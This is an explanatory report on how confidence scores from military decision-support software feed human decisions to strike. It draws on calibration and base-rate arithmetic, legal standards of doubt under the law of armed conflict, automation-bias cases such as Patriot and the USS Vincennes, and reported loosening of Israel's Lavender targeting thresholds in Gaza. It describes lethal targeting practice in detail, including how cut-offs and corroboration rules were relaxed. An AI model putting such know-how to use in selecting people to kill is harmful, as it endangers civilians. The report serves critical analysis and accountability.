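# How machine confidence scores affect human decisions to use lethal force

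## How a machine score becomes a decision to strike

Military targeting means deciding whom and what to attack, and with which weapon. Armed forces now do part of this with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves formal approval to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes such systems being used in Israel's operations in Gaza, Ukraine's war with Russia and the American war against Iran.

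Many of these systems can attach a confidence score to their output. The score is a number that shows how strongly the data fit a label such as "militant" or "rocket launcher". The label may apply to a person, a vehicle or a building. The officer who approves the strike may see the exact score, a rounded score, a colour that represents the score, or only the label.

The score's effect on that officer's judgment is hard to isolate because other influences are usually present too. The advice comes from a machine rather than a colleague, which may affect the decision whether or not a score is shown. The officer also works under orders and time pressure, which can lead to approval almost regardless of what the software recommends. It is therefore easy to mistake evidence about the effects of machine advice or haste for evidence about the effects of scores.

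### From phone data to a strike

Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, describes the whole sequence through an invented case in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. An army is watching a disused community centre across the border, where unmarked trucks come and go, and it tracks every phone that enters the area. One phone arrives and sends a text, which software intercepts and translates. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away, so no one checks the machine translation.

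The system then matches the phone's SIM card to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The army already uses call records, social media connections and facial recognition cameras to score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing force. Christo's score is 7. The software classifies everyone who scores 7 or above as a member of the opposing force, and an analyst must confirm or reject that rating.

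The threat counts as imminent, so she has three minutes. She scrolls through translated posts, a list of contacts and some camera sightings near a base, skips the rest and confirms. The system writes an intelligence report, and the unit's command quickly signs off and sends a drone. The drone's software labels some objects as crates and some figures as military-aged males. The analyst concludes that the crates probably hold weapons and urgently recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

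The number changes form several times along the way. The translation and the SIM match are both uncertain, and software could score each, but the story mentions no such scores. The analyst receives both as facts. If the model works in decimals, the 1-to-10 scale then rounds its output, so 6.6 and 7.4 both appear as seven, while 6.4 appears as six and falls below the cut-off. The cut-off is the score at or above which the organisation or its software treats a case as a target. Every case that reaches it gets the same label, "member", whether it scored seven or ten. A designer could also show every such case as a red marker.

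The last change would probably matter most to a commander.

The report sent up to command can leave out the score and present the machine's estimate as an analyst's finding. The commander reads that an analyst has confirmed a member of the enemy force, and may never learn that Christo had the lowest passing score or that the check took three minutes.

Real targeting cycles appear to follow the same steps. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes models that report a match "with a certainty of X%", a threshold that the Israeli military "likely" applies before a strike, and a commander who approves. It argues that the analyst and the commander must both understand how the model reached its figure, and that other intelligence should corroborate the match unless the figure is near 100 per cent, "and hopefully even then".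 It also concedes that outsiders cannot fully check claims about Israeli systems without access to them.

The cut-off is different from the decision threshold, which is how sure a person needs to be before approving a strike. Someone set Christo's cut-off at seven long before his phone entered the area. The analyst applies her threshold in her three minutes, and she could in principle require far more than a seven. If she approves whatever passes the cut-off, it has in effect replaced her threshold. Either standard can loosen without the other. Headquarters can lower the cut-off to six, or a tired analyst can accept weaker evidence for the same seven.

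The cut-off also determines which cases people see. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, says such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

### What the number measures

A score is calibrated if it matches outcomes, so that about 80 per cent of all cases scored 80 per cent prove correct. A classifier's scores are not necessarily calibrated. In a random forest, a common type of classifier, many decision trees each vote on a label. If 80 trees in 100 vote "militant", the software can display 80 per cent, but that figure measures only how many trees agree. A neural network usually ends with a step that converts an unbounded number into one between 0 and 1, so the output looks like a probability whether or not it is calibrated. Such scores may still rank people sensibly, with likelier militants scoring higher, even if every score is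 too high.

Even a score that was calibrated in testing can be miscalibrated in use. Suppose engineers test a model on files of which half belong to militants, and find that 80 per cent of the people it scores at 80 are militants. The army then runs the model on a population in which 3 per cent are militants. If the model otherwise behaves exactly as before, the screen will still show 80 for some people, but only about 11 per cent of them will be militants, because militants are much rarer in this population. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was built and tested and those in which it is used.

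Engineers have methods for correcting scores, but they require somebody to find out whether the people scored 80, for example, were labelled correctly. RUSI similarly says that a model will repeat its errors, and may get worse, unless the results of assessments after a strike go back into it.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are what the system says they are, so it describes the whole list above the cut-off rather than any one score. It depends heavily on how rare the target is. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are militants. A strict cut-off catches 80 per cent of the militants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. A looser one catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 3 per cent.

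| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Added by loosening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Militants flagged | 24,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Others flagged | 9,700 | 29,100 | 19,400 |
| Total flagged | 33,700 | 56,100 | 22,400 |
| Precision | 71% | 48% | 13% |

An error rate of 1 per cent applied to 970,000 people produces 9,700 errors. The strict system classifies 98.4 per cent of the population correctly, yet 29 per cent of the people on its list are not militants. At the looser setting, overall accuracy falls only to 96.8 per cent, but more than half the people listed are not militants.

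The right-hand column is the most useful one for deciding whether to change a cut-off. Only about 13 per cent of the names added by loosening the cut-off are militants, compared with 48 per cent of the whole list. The figure for the whole list is higher because it includes the names from the strict list, more of which are militants. Analysts would also have to review the extra names, and 22,400 of them would take 1,120 hours at Christo's three minutes each.

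### Why a cut-off is a value judgment

Decision theory has a simple rule for how sure is sure enough. Let *p* be the probability that the target is what the label claims, *B* the benefit of a correct strike and *C* the cost of a mistaken one. A strike then has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Counting no strike as zero, the strike comes out ahead when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a mistaken strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold for striking is a 50 per cent probability that the strike is correct. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if a mistaken strike is four times as bad as a correct one is good, and to 95 per cent if it is nineteen times as bad.

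Under the same rule, striking everyone whom the looser cut-off added, at 13 per cent, makes sense only if the benefit of killing one militant exceeds the harm of about six and a half mistaken strikes. An officer who lowers a cut-off to lengthen the target list may never have considered this ratio. Testing can show how many militants and civilians each setting will flag, but it cannot supply *B* and *C*, so the choice of cut-off is a value judgment even when a technician makes it.

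The formula requires a calibrated *p*, which a raw score may not be. It leaves out harm to bystanders unless somebody adds it to the costs, and it leaves out the option of waiting for better information, which is often the real alternative to striking now. It is also not the legal test. The law of armed conflict has its own rule for doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and an attacker cannot satisfy that rule by assigning a large value to *B*.

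### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does not act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is accurate enough to follow. Because both definitions depend on the machine's accuracy, a high approval rate is weak evidence of bias by itself. An analyst who accepts nearly every recommendation from an excellent system may not be biased. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the two bodies of research suggest different tendencies, since studies of aversion find that people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise.

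The usual military example of automation bias is Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire on them with little human input. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The jet's identification transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly, engage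 early and trust the system. If they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

A Patriot unit later destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign. Nine hit enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a precision of 82 per cent.

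The low base rate of enemy missiles caused much of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared those nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 flights to each missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a very low error rate, but because there were so few missiles to engage, almost one engagement in five was an attack on friendly aircraft.

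Hawley attributes automation bias to the operators but traces it to decisions that others had made years earlier. Operational tests had exposed the misclassification problem, but the crews' training never covered it, and the organisation's culture favoured "trusting the system without question". The Patriot case is good evidence that people will fire on a machine's wrong label, but it tells us little about confidence scores, because the crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol and no percentage. We also cannot tell from this case whether the operators were biased towards trusting the machine or were obeying their training with a minute to decide.

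Writers often cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, displays and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to take this in. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) says instead that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much.

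In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff writes that the Aegis system could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". An operator first entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor had left his instrument's range setting on the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, and it picked up a military transponder code, probably from an aircraft on the ground there. Because of that reading, another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen.

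The Aegis consoles correctly showed the aircraft climbing throughout and sending a transponder code of a type civilian aircraft use, although military aircraft can send it too. But the large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude in real time. In the last minute or so, an officer relayed a report to him that the aircraft was descending towards them. That officer had not checked his own console, and later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired had he relied on the system's data alone.

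The crew neglected correct machine data, which resembles algorithm aversion. But the inquiry blamed stress and a tendency to distort information to fit an expected attack, and found no settled distrust of the computer. And the wrong label began with too much trust in a stray instrument reading.

In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, offers another explanation for the report of a descent. Cox writes that the captain asked about the contact by its old track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to an American jet descending towards its carrier. The inquiry's timeline is consistent with this. It records that an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was by then some 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the supposed F-14. If Cox is right, the crew mistook a correct reading of the American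 jet for a reading of the contact.

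## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

Neither the Patriot crew nor the captain of the *Vincennes* knew for certain what was flying towards them. The law of armed conflict does not require certainty, but it limits how much doubt an attacker can accept. The two main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. Many lawyers think both rules also bind non-members as customary law.

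Under article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally have a civilian use. Article 57 applies earlier and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military.

In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, legal scholar Adil Haque argues that attackers verifying a target must look for evidence that would be out of place if the target were civilian. His example is an American-led coalition's bombing of two homes in Mosul in September 2015, which killed four members of the Razzo family. Analysts had 95 minutes of drone footage, spread over three days, in which unarmed men opened a gate for arriving cars. The coalition's report treated this as "access control"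 at an Islamic State (ISIS) site. But men also open gates at family homes, and evidence that is equally likely for a military and a civilian target should not change the estimated probability that the target is military. A model trained on the habits of known militants can lead to the same mistake if nobody checks how many civilians share those habits.

The treaty does not define how much doubt bars an attack. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces this gap to the treaty's drafting conference. Delegates rejected an amendment that would have kept the presumption until someone established the person's status, and another that would have kept it until there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act. Governments and courts have since adopted different readings. The readings below come from Haque's article, Michael Schmitt's contribution to the Articles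 of War series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), and Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts's contribution to the same series.

| Reading | Doubt that rules out an attack |
| --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Any uncertainty, until there is proof to the contrary |
| Spain | Any doubt |
| United Kingdom and France | Substantial doubt that remains after assessing the available information, subject to the commander's duty to protect troops and the military situation |
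| Norway | Depends on the consequences of not attacking |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause |
| Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, *Galić* trial judgment | Enough to make it unreasonable to believe that the target is a combatant |

None of these gives a percentage. A Dutch officer who took the first reading literally could not strike on a calibrated score of 95, because it leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the person is a civilian. A British officer would have to decide whether one in twenty is "substantial", and might decide differently if troops were under fire. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, Articles of War, 2025) finds general agreement that an attacker does not need "absolute conviction", but little agreement beyond that.

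### American law and strike policy

The US Department of Defense's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that any such presumption existed, partly because a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. The department reversed this position in July 2023, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an international law journal. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

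Attackers may proceed "even if they have some doubt". They must decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and try to reduce the risk to civilians. The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What counts as reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

Under the manual's new text, commanders may not act on speculation, and without further information, being a military-aged male is only a speculative reason to target someone. In Airwars's hypothetical case, the drone's software labelled the figures it detected as military-aged males. The manual's examples of precautions include reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information used to identify a target, which would be hard for a commander who did not know how often the system was wrong.

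Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far. The treaty's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons. That article applies only when there is doubt, whereas American commanders must now start from the presumption. Brian Cox, a retired army lawyer, complains in another Articles of War post that nobody has told commanders how much information overcomes the presumption. Schmitt welcomes the revision and thinks no single threshold could suit every attack. A software cut-off of seven out of ten would give Cox a figure, but nothing in the manual would make it the legal threshold.

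American strike policy has sometimes been stricter than the law. In Afghanistan and Iraq, troops needed "positive identification", which their rules defined as "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military target. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, the Obama administration's 2013 policy required "near certainty". Schmitt and Schauss note that this standard applied both to the identity of the target and to the expectation that non-combatants would not be harmed.

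The 2013 policy's second requirement, near certainty that no bystander would be hurt, is probably the bigger difference. Under the separate legal rule of proportionality, attackers who are reasonably certain about the target may attack even when they expect to kill bystanders, provided the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A high score for the target's identity does not indicate whether anyone else is in the building.

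The first Trump administration relaxed the 2013 rules in 2017, the Biden administration tightened them in 2022, and the second Trump administration loosened them again in early 2025. The Hill reported at the time that US Africa Command still distinguished deliberate strikes, in which military lawyers must determine that the targets are lawful combatants, from defensive strikes to protect forces in imminent danger. It also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired three military lawyers, whom he called "roadblocks". The 2023 manual appears to still be in force as of 2026. The administration does not appear to have published its current certainty standard for counterterrorism strikes, so it is unclear whether "near certainty" is still required in any form.

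### Whether the required certainty can be a number

Schmitt and Schauss come closest to writing the legal test as mathematics. On their account, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. As far as identification goes, their test amounts to the decision rule from the previous section with two additions. The strike must actually kill the person it hits (probability *k*), and the death must produce the military effect the attacker wants (*n*, between 0 and 1). For people, *k* is usually the same whether or not the identification is correct, so it cancels. With *B* as the value of the military effect and *C* as the harm of striking a protected person by mistake, that leaves

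*p* > *C* / (*nB* + *C*).

If *n* is 1 and the death of an enemy commander is worth four times the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, the required probability is 20 per cent. It rises to 33 per cent if a deputy would soon take over, so that *n* is one half. For an ordinary fighter whose death is worth half the harm of a mistake, it is 67 per cent when *n* is 1.

These figures are illustrations. Schmitt and Schauss give no figures, and they warn against applying the formula mechanically because nobody can put exact values on its terms. They defend the formula by arguing that the law already balances military necessity against humanity elsewhere. Under the proportionality rule, for example, a larger military advantage can justify more harm to bystanders.

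In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Haque argues that this kind of balancing would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably civilians. He objects that it treats a mistaken killing and a missed enemy as harms of the same kind, whereas killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to prevent a death. The 20 per cent result illustrates the problem. If commanders struck people who each had a 20 per cent chance of being the enemy commander, four in five of those killed would be someone else, and many or all of those could be civilians.

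Haque therefore requires, at minimum, that a soldier reasonably believe the target is a combatant, however valuable the target might be. Beyond that minimum, the required certainty varies with the stakes. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, a soldier who sees three armed men posing no immediate threat must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. Reasonable confidence is enough if the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, and reasonable belief is enough if they seem about to attack many more. For most targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants.

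Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law, and that their approach better matches how states and the Red Cross describe the rule. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), an article in moral philosophy, accepts a floor but proposes a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually take to mean more likely than not. It argues that tests of belief raise conceptual and practical problems. It also argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die, once in the floor and again above it, and that this difference matters less when soldiers owe special duties to one another.

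Schmitt and Schauss also discuss Geoffrey Corn's proposal, which uses four standards of certainty from American law on searches and other intrusions. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack conventional military targets, while objects normally in civilian use would require probable cause. Attacks on civilians who take part in fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, and attacks on unconventional targets away from active hostilities would require something like clear and convincing proof. Lawyers can attach rough percentages to these standards, but the standard required depends on the kind of target and the setting, so a single percentage cut-off for a whole territory would not fit Corn's proposal.

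A different objection is that no probability of this kind can settle a person's legal status. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, examines a reported Israeli system that scored people in Gaza. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Andersin argues that deciding whether they do requires an assessment of conduct, context and intention that is "not a numerical one". Software can find correlations, such as a pattern of calls that resembles a militant's, but it cannot establish the reason for the pattern. Facial recognition may correctly identify someone without establishing their legal status.

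If an army knows that 90 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, but not which ones, each man has a perfectly calibrated 90 per cent chance of being a fighter. If that probability were enough to justify an attack, the army could target all 100 men, including the ten civilians, without learning anything about any individual. The American rule on military-aged males seems to exclude at least the crudest version of this reasoning.

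Defenders of probability can answer that all identification relies on generalisations. A soldier who fires at a man in enemy uniform relies on what is usually true of people who wear it. A score based on someone's own calls and movements is also more than a statistic about his neighbourhood. This seems right, so a score can count as evidence, but it does not follow that passing a cut-off settles the question. Haque's later test, which Schmitt and Schauss describe, requires the evidence that a person is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence against, and to be substantial or reliable enough to justify any belief at all. A score of 80 might come from three phone contacts or from months of surveillance, and the screen would not show which.

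### What people assume about strangers near a target

The civilian presumption also conflicts with what many people seem to assume. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five studies with 2,204 online participants. In the first study, run in 2016, 464 Americans read about a pilot who could fire a missile at a farmhouse. The missile would kill an ISIS chemical weapons maker and a second person, whose identity the researchers varied. When the second person was another ISIS soldier, 78 per cent said the pilot should fire. The figure was 24 per cent when that person was an innocent farmer and 58.5 per cent when nothing was known about them.

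A repeat with 271 Americans in 2020 found a similar pattern. In a follow-up, 93 people read only the version with the unknown bystander, and 61 per cent thought he belonged to ISIS. On average, the group put the chance at 58 per cent. The average was 71 per cent among those who would fire and 46 per cent among those who would not, although some may have decided first and adjusted their estimate to fit.

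The second study is the most relevant to confidence scores because it gave 297 people an explicit probability. The text put the chance that the bystander belonged to ISIS at between 0 and 100 per cent, in steps of ten. Support for firing rose slowly with this probability, with each extra percentage point raising the odds of a yes by about 2 per cent. At 50 per cent, about four in ten people would fire, and three in ten would even when the bystander was certainly a civilian. These proportions are rough because each is based on only about 27 people. The scenario did not involve a machine, so the study is evidence about how people respond to stated probabilities, not to machine advice.

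Support for firing was also lower when people were told the chance was 50-50 than it had been in the first study when people were given no information. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and the main target was now an ISIS leader, but it suggests that telling people the actual odds could sometimes make them less willing to fire when they would otherwise assume the worst.

The remaining studies limit the finding. In the third, 203 Americans read about either ISIS or an invented war, and the setting made no clear difference. Only about half called the stranger an enemy, though their average estimates were still about 56 per cent. In the fourth, with 579 Americans, the bystander was a reporter. Answers depended on whether he supported ISIS but not on his nationality, and people who accepted "total war", in which civilians are legitimate targets, were more willing to fire. In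 the fifth, only 32.5 per cent of British participants would fire on the unidentified person, which was not significantly different from the share in any other version. They still rated him as more deserving of death than the known bystanders who were not ISIS soldiers.

None of this research tested military personnel. A 58 per cent suspicion leaves plenty of doubt, even though there is some reason to suspect someone sitting with a known enemy. The stranger therefore counts as a civilian under article 50(1), so the attacker must include his death when weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

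### Large numbers of lawful targets

Even a force that identified every target correctly could use these systems to cause far more destruction. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) sets out an argument he developed with Yuval Shany. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. An army that attacked them all would move closer to the legal limit without crossing it.

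At fifty targets a day, the system would produce 18,250 a year. If 10 per cent of the targets in each case were mistakes, the analysts would produce 10 wrong targets a year and the system 1,825. Shereshevsky's argument does not depend on such errors, but they add to the problem, because a standard of certainty for each attack does not limit the number of attacks.

As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany discuss tightening the proportionality rule. Strikes that rely on decision-support systems could be presumptively illegal when civilian harm exceeds a fixed level, or lawful only against high-value targets. This would quantify permissible harm but still leave open how certain an attacker must be. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define, and that a defender might respond by moving its forces closer to civilians. He also presents the argument as theoretical. An army set on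 widespread destruction might pursue it without such software, and nobody yet knows how much difference the software makes.

### Rules on military AI

Rules written for military AI mostly concern human control and training, and do not set a level of certainty that an attacker must reach. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so software that only recommends targets to an analyst may fall outside it.

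The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader but not binding. States that endorse it agree to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has also included measures against automation bias in its draft texts, though its mandate is limited to weapons.

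An article in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026) describes an Israeli "Target Room" in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets, and says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. It lists automation bias among the technical challenges. It recommends that commanders learn which data a system uses, how the system weights them and where they are vulnerable, and practise recognising anomalies in simulations.

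## Lavender: rating people in Gaza from 1 to 100

Israeli intelligence officers who worked on strikes in Gaza have described a much less thorough review than the one in the Target Room. Their accounts are about Lavender, a decision-support system that reportedly rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender is the best-documented case of threshold drift, the repeated or gradual loosening of the cut-off or the decision threshold under pressure, with or without a formal decision.

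Nearly all the first-hand evidence comes from two investigations. Abraham (2024) published the first, *‘Lavender’*, in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. It relied on six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war, and reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The Washington Post published the second in December 2024, and the NZ Herald reprinted it. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems and obtained documents. Most of the people quoted are anonymous, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they say.

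Later accounts confirm less than their number suggests, because some reuse the same testimony. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 shared its officers' accounts with the Guardian. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, but they had already published some of that testimony in the earlier reports.

### How the system produced a rating

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army gave it information about known members of the military wing of Hamas, which governed Gaza and led the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel, and of the smaller armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features these people shared and looked for those features in everyone else. The Post's sources say a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known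 militant, often changed their address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

Published accounts differ on how Lavender was trained. An article from the Lieber Institute at West Point describes supervised learning from labelled data. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with two researchers who have written about Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says it used positive-unlabelled learning. In that method, engineers label some confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, including any militants the army has not yet found.

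Such a model's raw output can estimate how likely a person with certain features is to be on the army's existing list, which is lower than the probability that they are a militant. Engineers estimate that second probability by dividing the raw output by the share of all militants who are on the list. If the list includes one militant in four, a raw output of 20 per cent becomes 80 per cent. If the army wrongly believes the list includes only one in five, the same person gets 100 per cent.

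The conversion works only if the known militants are typical of the unknown ones, and they probably were not. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and those were the people it now wanted to find. Neither investigation reports whether the army converted the ratings this way. A rating of 70 may have meant only that someone looked more like a known militant than a person rated 60 did.

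The war probably caused distribution shift. Frequent moves and new phones may help identify militants in peacetime, but they are poor evidence when most of the population is fleeing. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war, lose contact with relatives, and hand phones to friends or wives. Unless engineers removed or reweighted those features, displacement could have raised the ratings of civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

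### Whom the army labelled a militant

Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who carry out rescues and fight fires. The source complained that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely.

Even a perfectly calibrated score would then overstate the chance that a person was a militant. Suppose a fifth of the people labelled as operatives were rescue workers or ministry staff who did no fighting, and the same was true of people who scored 90 and matched the label. Of every 100 people with that score, 90 would match the label but only 72 would be militants.

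If the model learns from mislabelled rescue workers that their pattern of calls is a sign of militancy, it can also flag other civilians who communicate in a similar way. Abraham's sources said that Lavender flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people who used a phone that an operative had once owned.

Some cases have no obvious correct label. One source asked whether an unpaid helper or a person who has left the organisation counts as a Hamas operative. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Under that division, whoever put rescue workers in the training data had in effect made a legal decision before the software rated anyone.

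### How the standards loosened

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for senior operatives whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was senior and find out where he lived and when he was there. The list held a few dozen names. After 7 October, Abraham's sources say, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. Officers could not research tens of thousands of people in the same way.

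They were also under pressure to find targets quickly. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth on a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets." The exchange was about air strikes in general and did not mention Lavender.

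About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. Until then the army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool, but it now gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. They no longer had to find out why the software had flagged someone or look at the underlying intelligence. Abraham's sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order.

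The cut-off also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets above it, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more targets. Neither investigation reports what rating made a person a target, before or after these changes.

According to B., the list peaked at 37,000 people. This is the number of people the system marked, not the number the army attacked. The list grew because of a broader definition of a Hamas operative as well as a lower cut-off. B. said that the army sometimes used a broader definition, and the system then returned police officers and civil defence staff. A lower cut-off adds people who look less like the training examples, whereas a rescue worker can be a correct match with a very high rating if the definition is broad enough. It is unclear from B.'s account how much each change contributed to the 37,000.

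The Post reports that officers also needed less evidence to validate a prediction from Lavender. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence, but two people said it cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person thought it was acceptable in wartime for soldiers to do only half the usual intelligence work on a prediction, but objected that they sometimes did none.

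Some of the loosening happened well below the high command. One of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The army used such systems, including one called Where's Daddy?, to alert officers when a marked person entered his home.

Only B. describes attacks at a lower cut-off on slow days. The evidence for the change in the corroboration rule is stronger, because two people described it to another news organisation. The timing is also unclear. E., an officer, said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But other sources say the army approved wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. One of them said the tracking systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until after ground troops entered Gaza.

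### What the 90 per cent figure measures

The manual check measured precision in one sample at one cut-off. The 90 per cent result does not mean that the people in the sample were rated 90, or that each had a 90 per cent chance of being a militant.

The sample was also small enough for chance to matter. If it contained 300 people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

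or 3.4 percentage points, so the true precision could plausibly have been anywhere from about 87 to 93 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that range would mean between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names.

Even this calculation assumes that precision stayed the same as the list grew. If people with higher ratings were more likely to be militants, the names added by a lower cut-off would have contained a larger share of mistakes than those already on the list. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, also treats the error rate as fixed when it describes Lavender as having a "10% identification error margin". Suppose 20,000 people were above the cut-off that the army tested, and that lowering it later added another 17,000. The table shows how the result depends on the share of mistakes among the added names.

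| Militants among the added names | Wrong names on the whole list | Precision of the whole list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3,700 | 90% |
| 70% | 7,100 | 81% |
| 50% | 10,500 | 72% |
| 30% | 13,900 | 62% |

The split between 20,000 and 17,000 is invented. To find out which row was closest to the truth, the army would have needed to check a new sample of the added names, and neither investigation mentions such a check.

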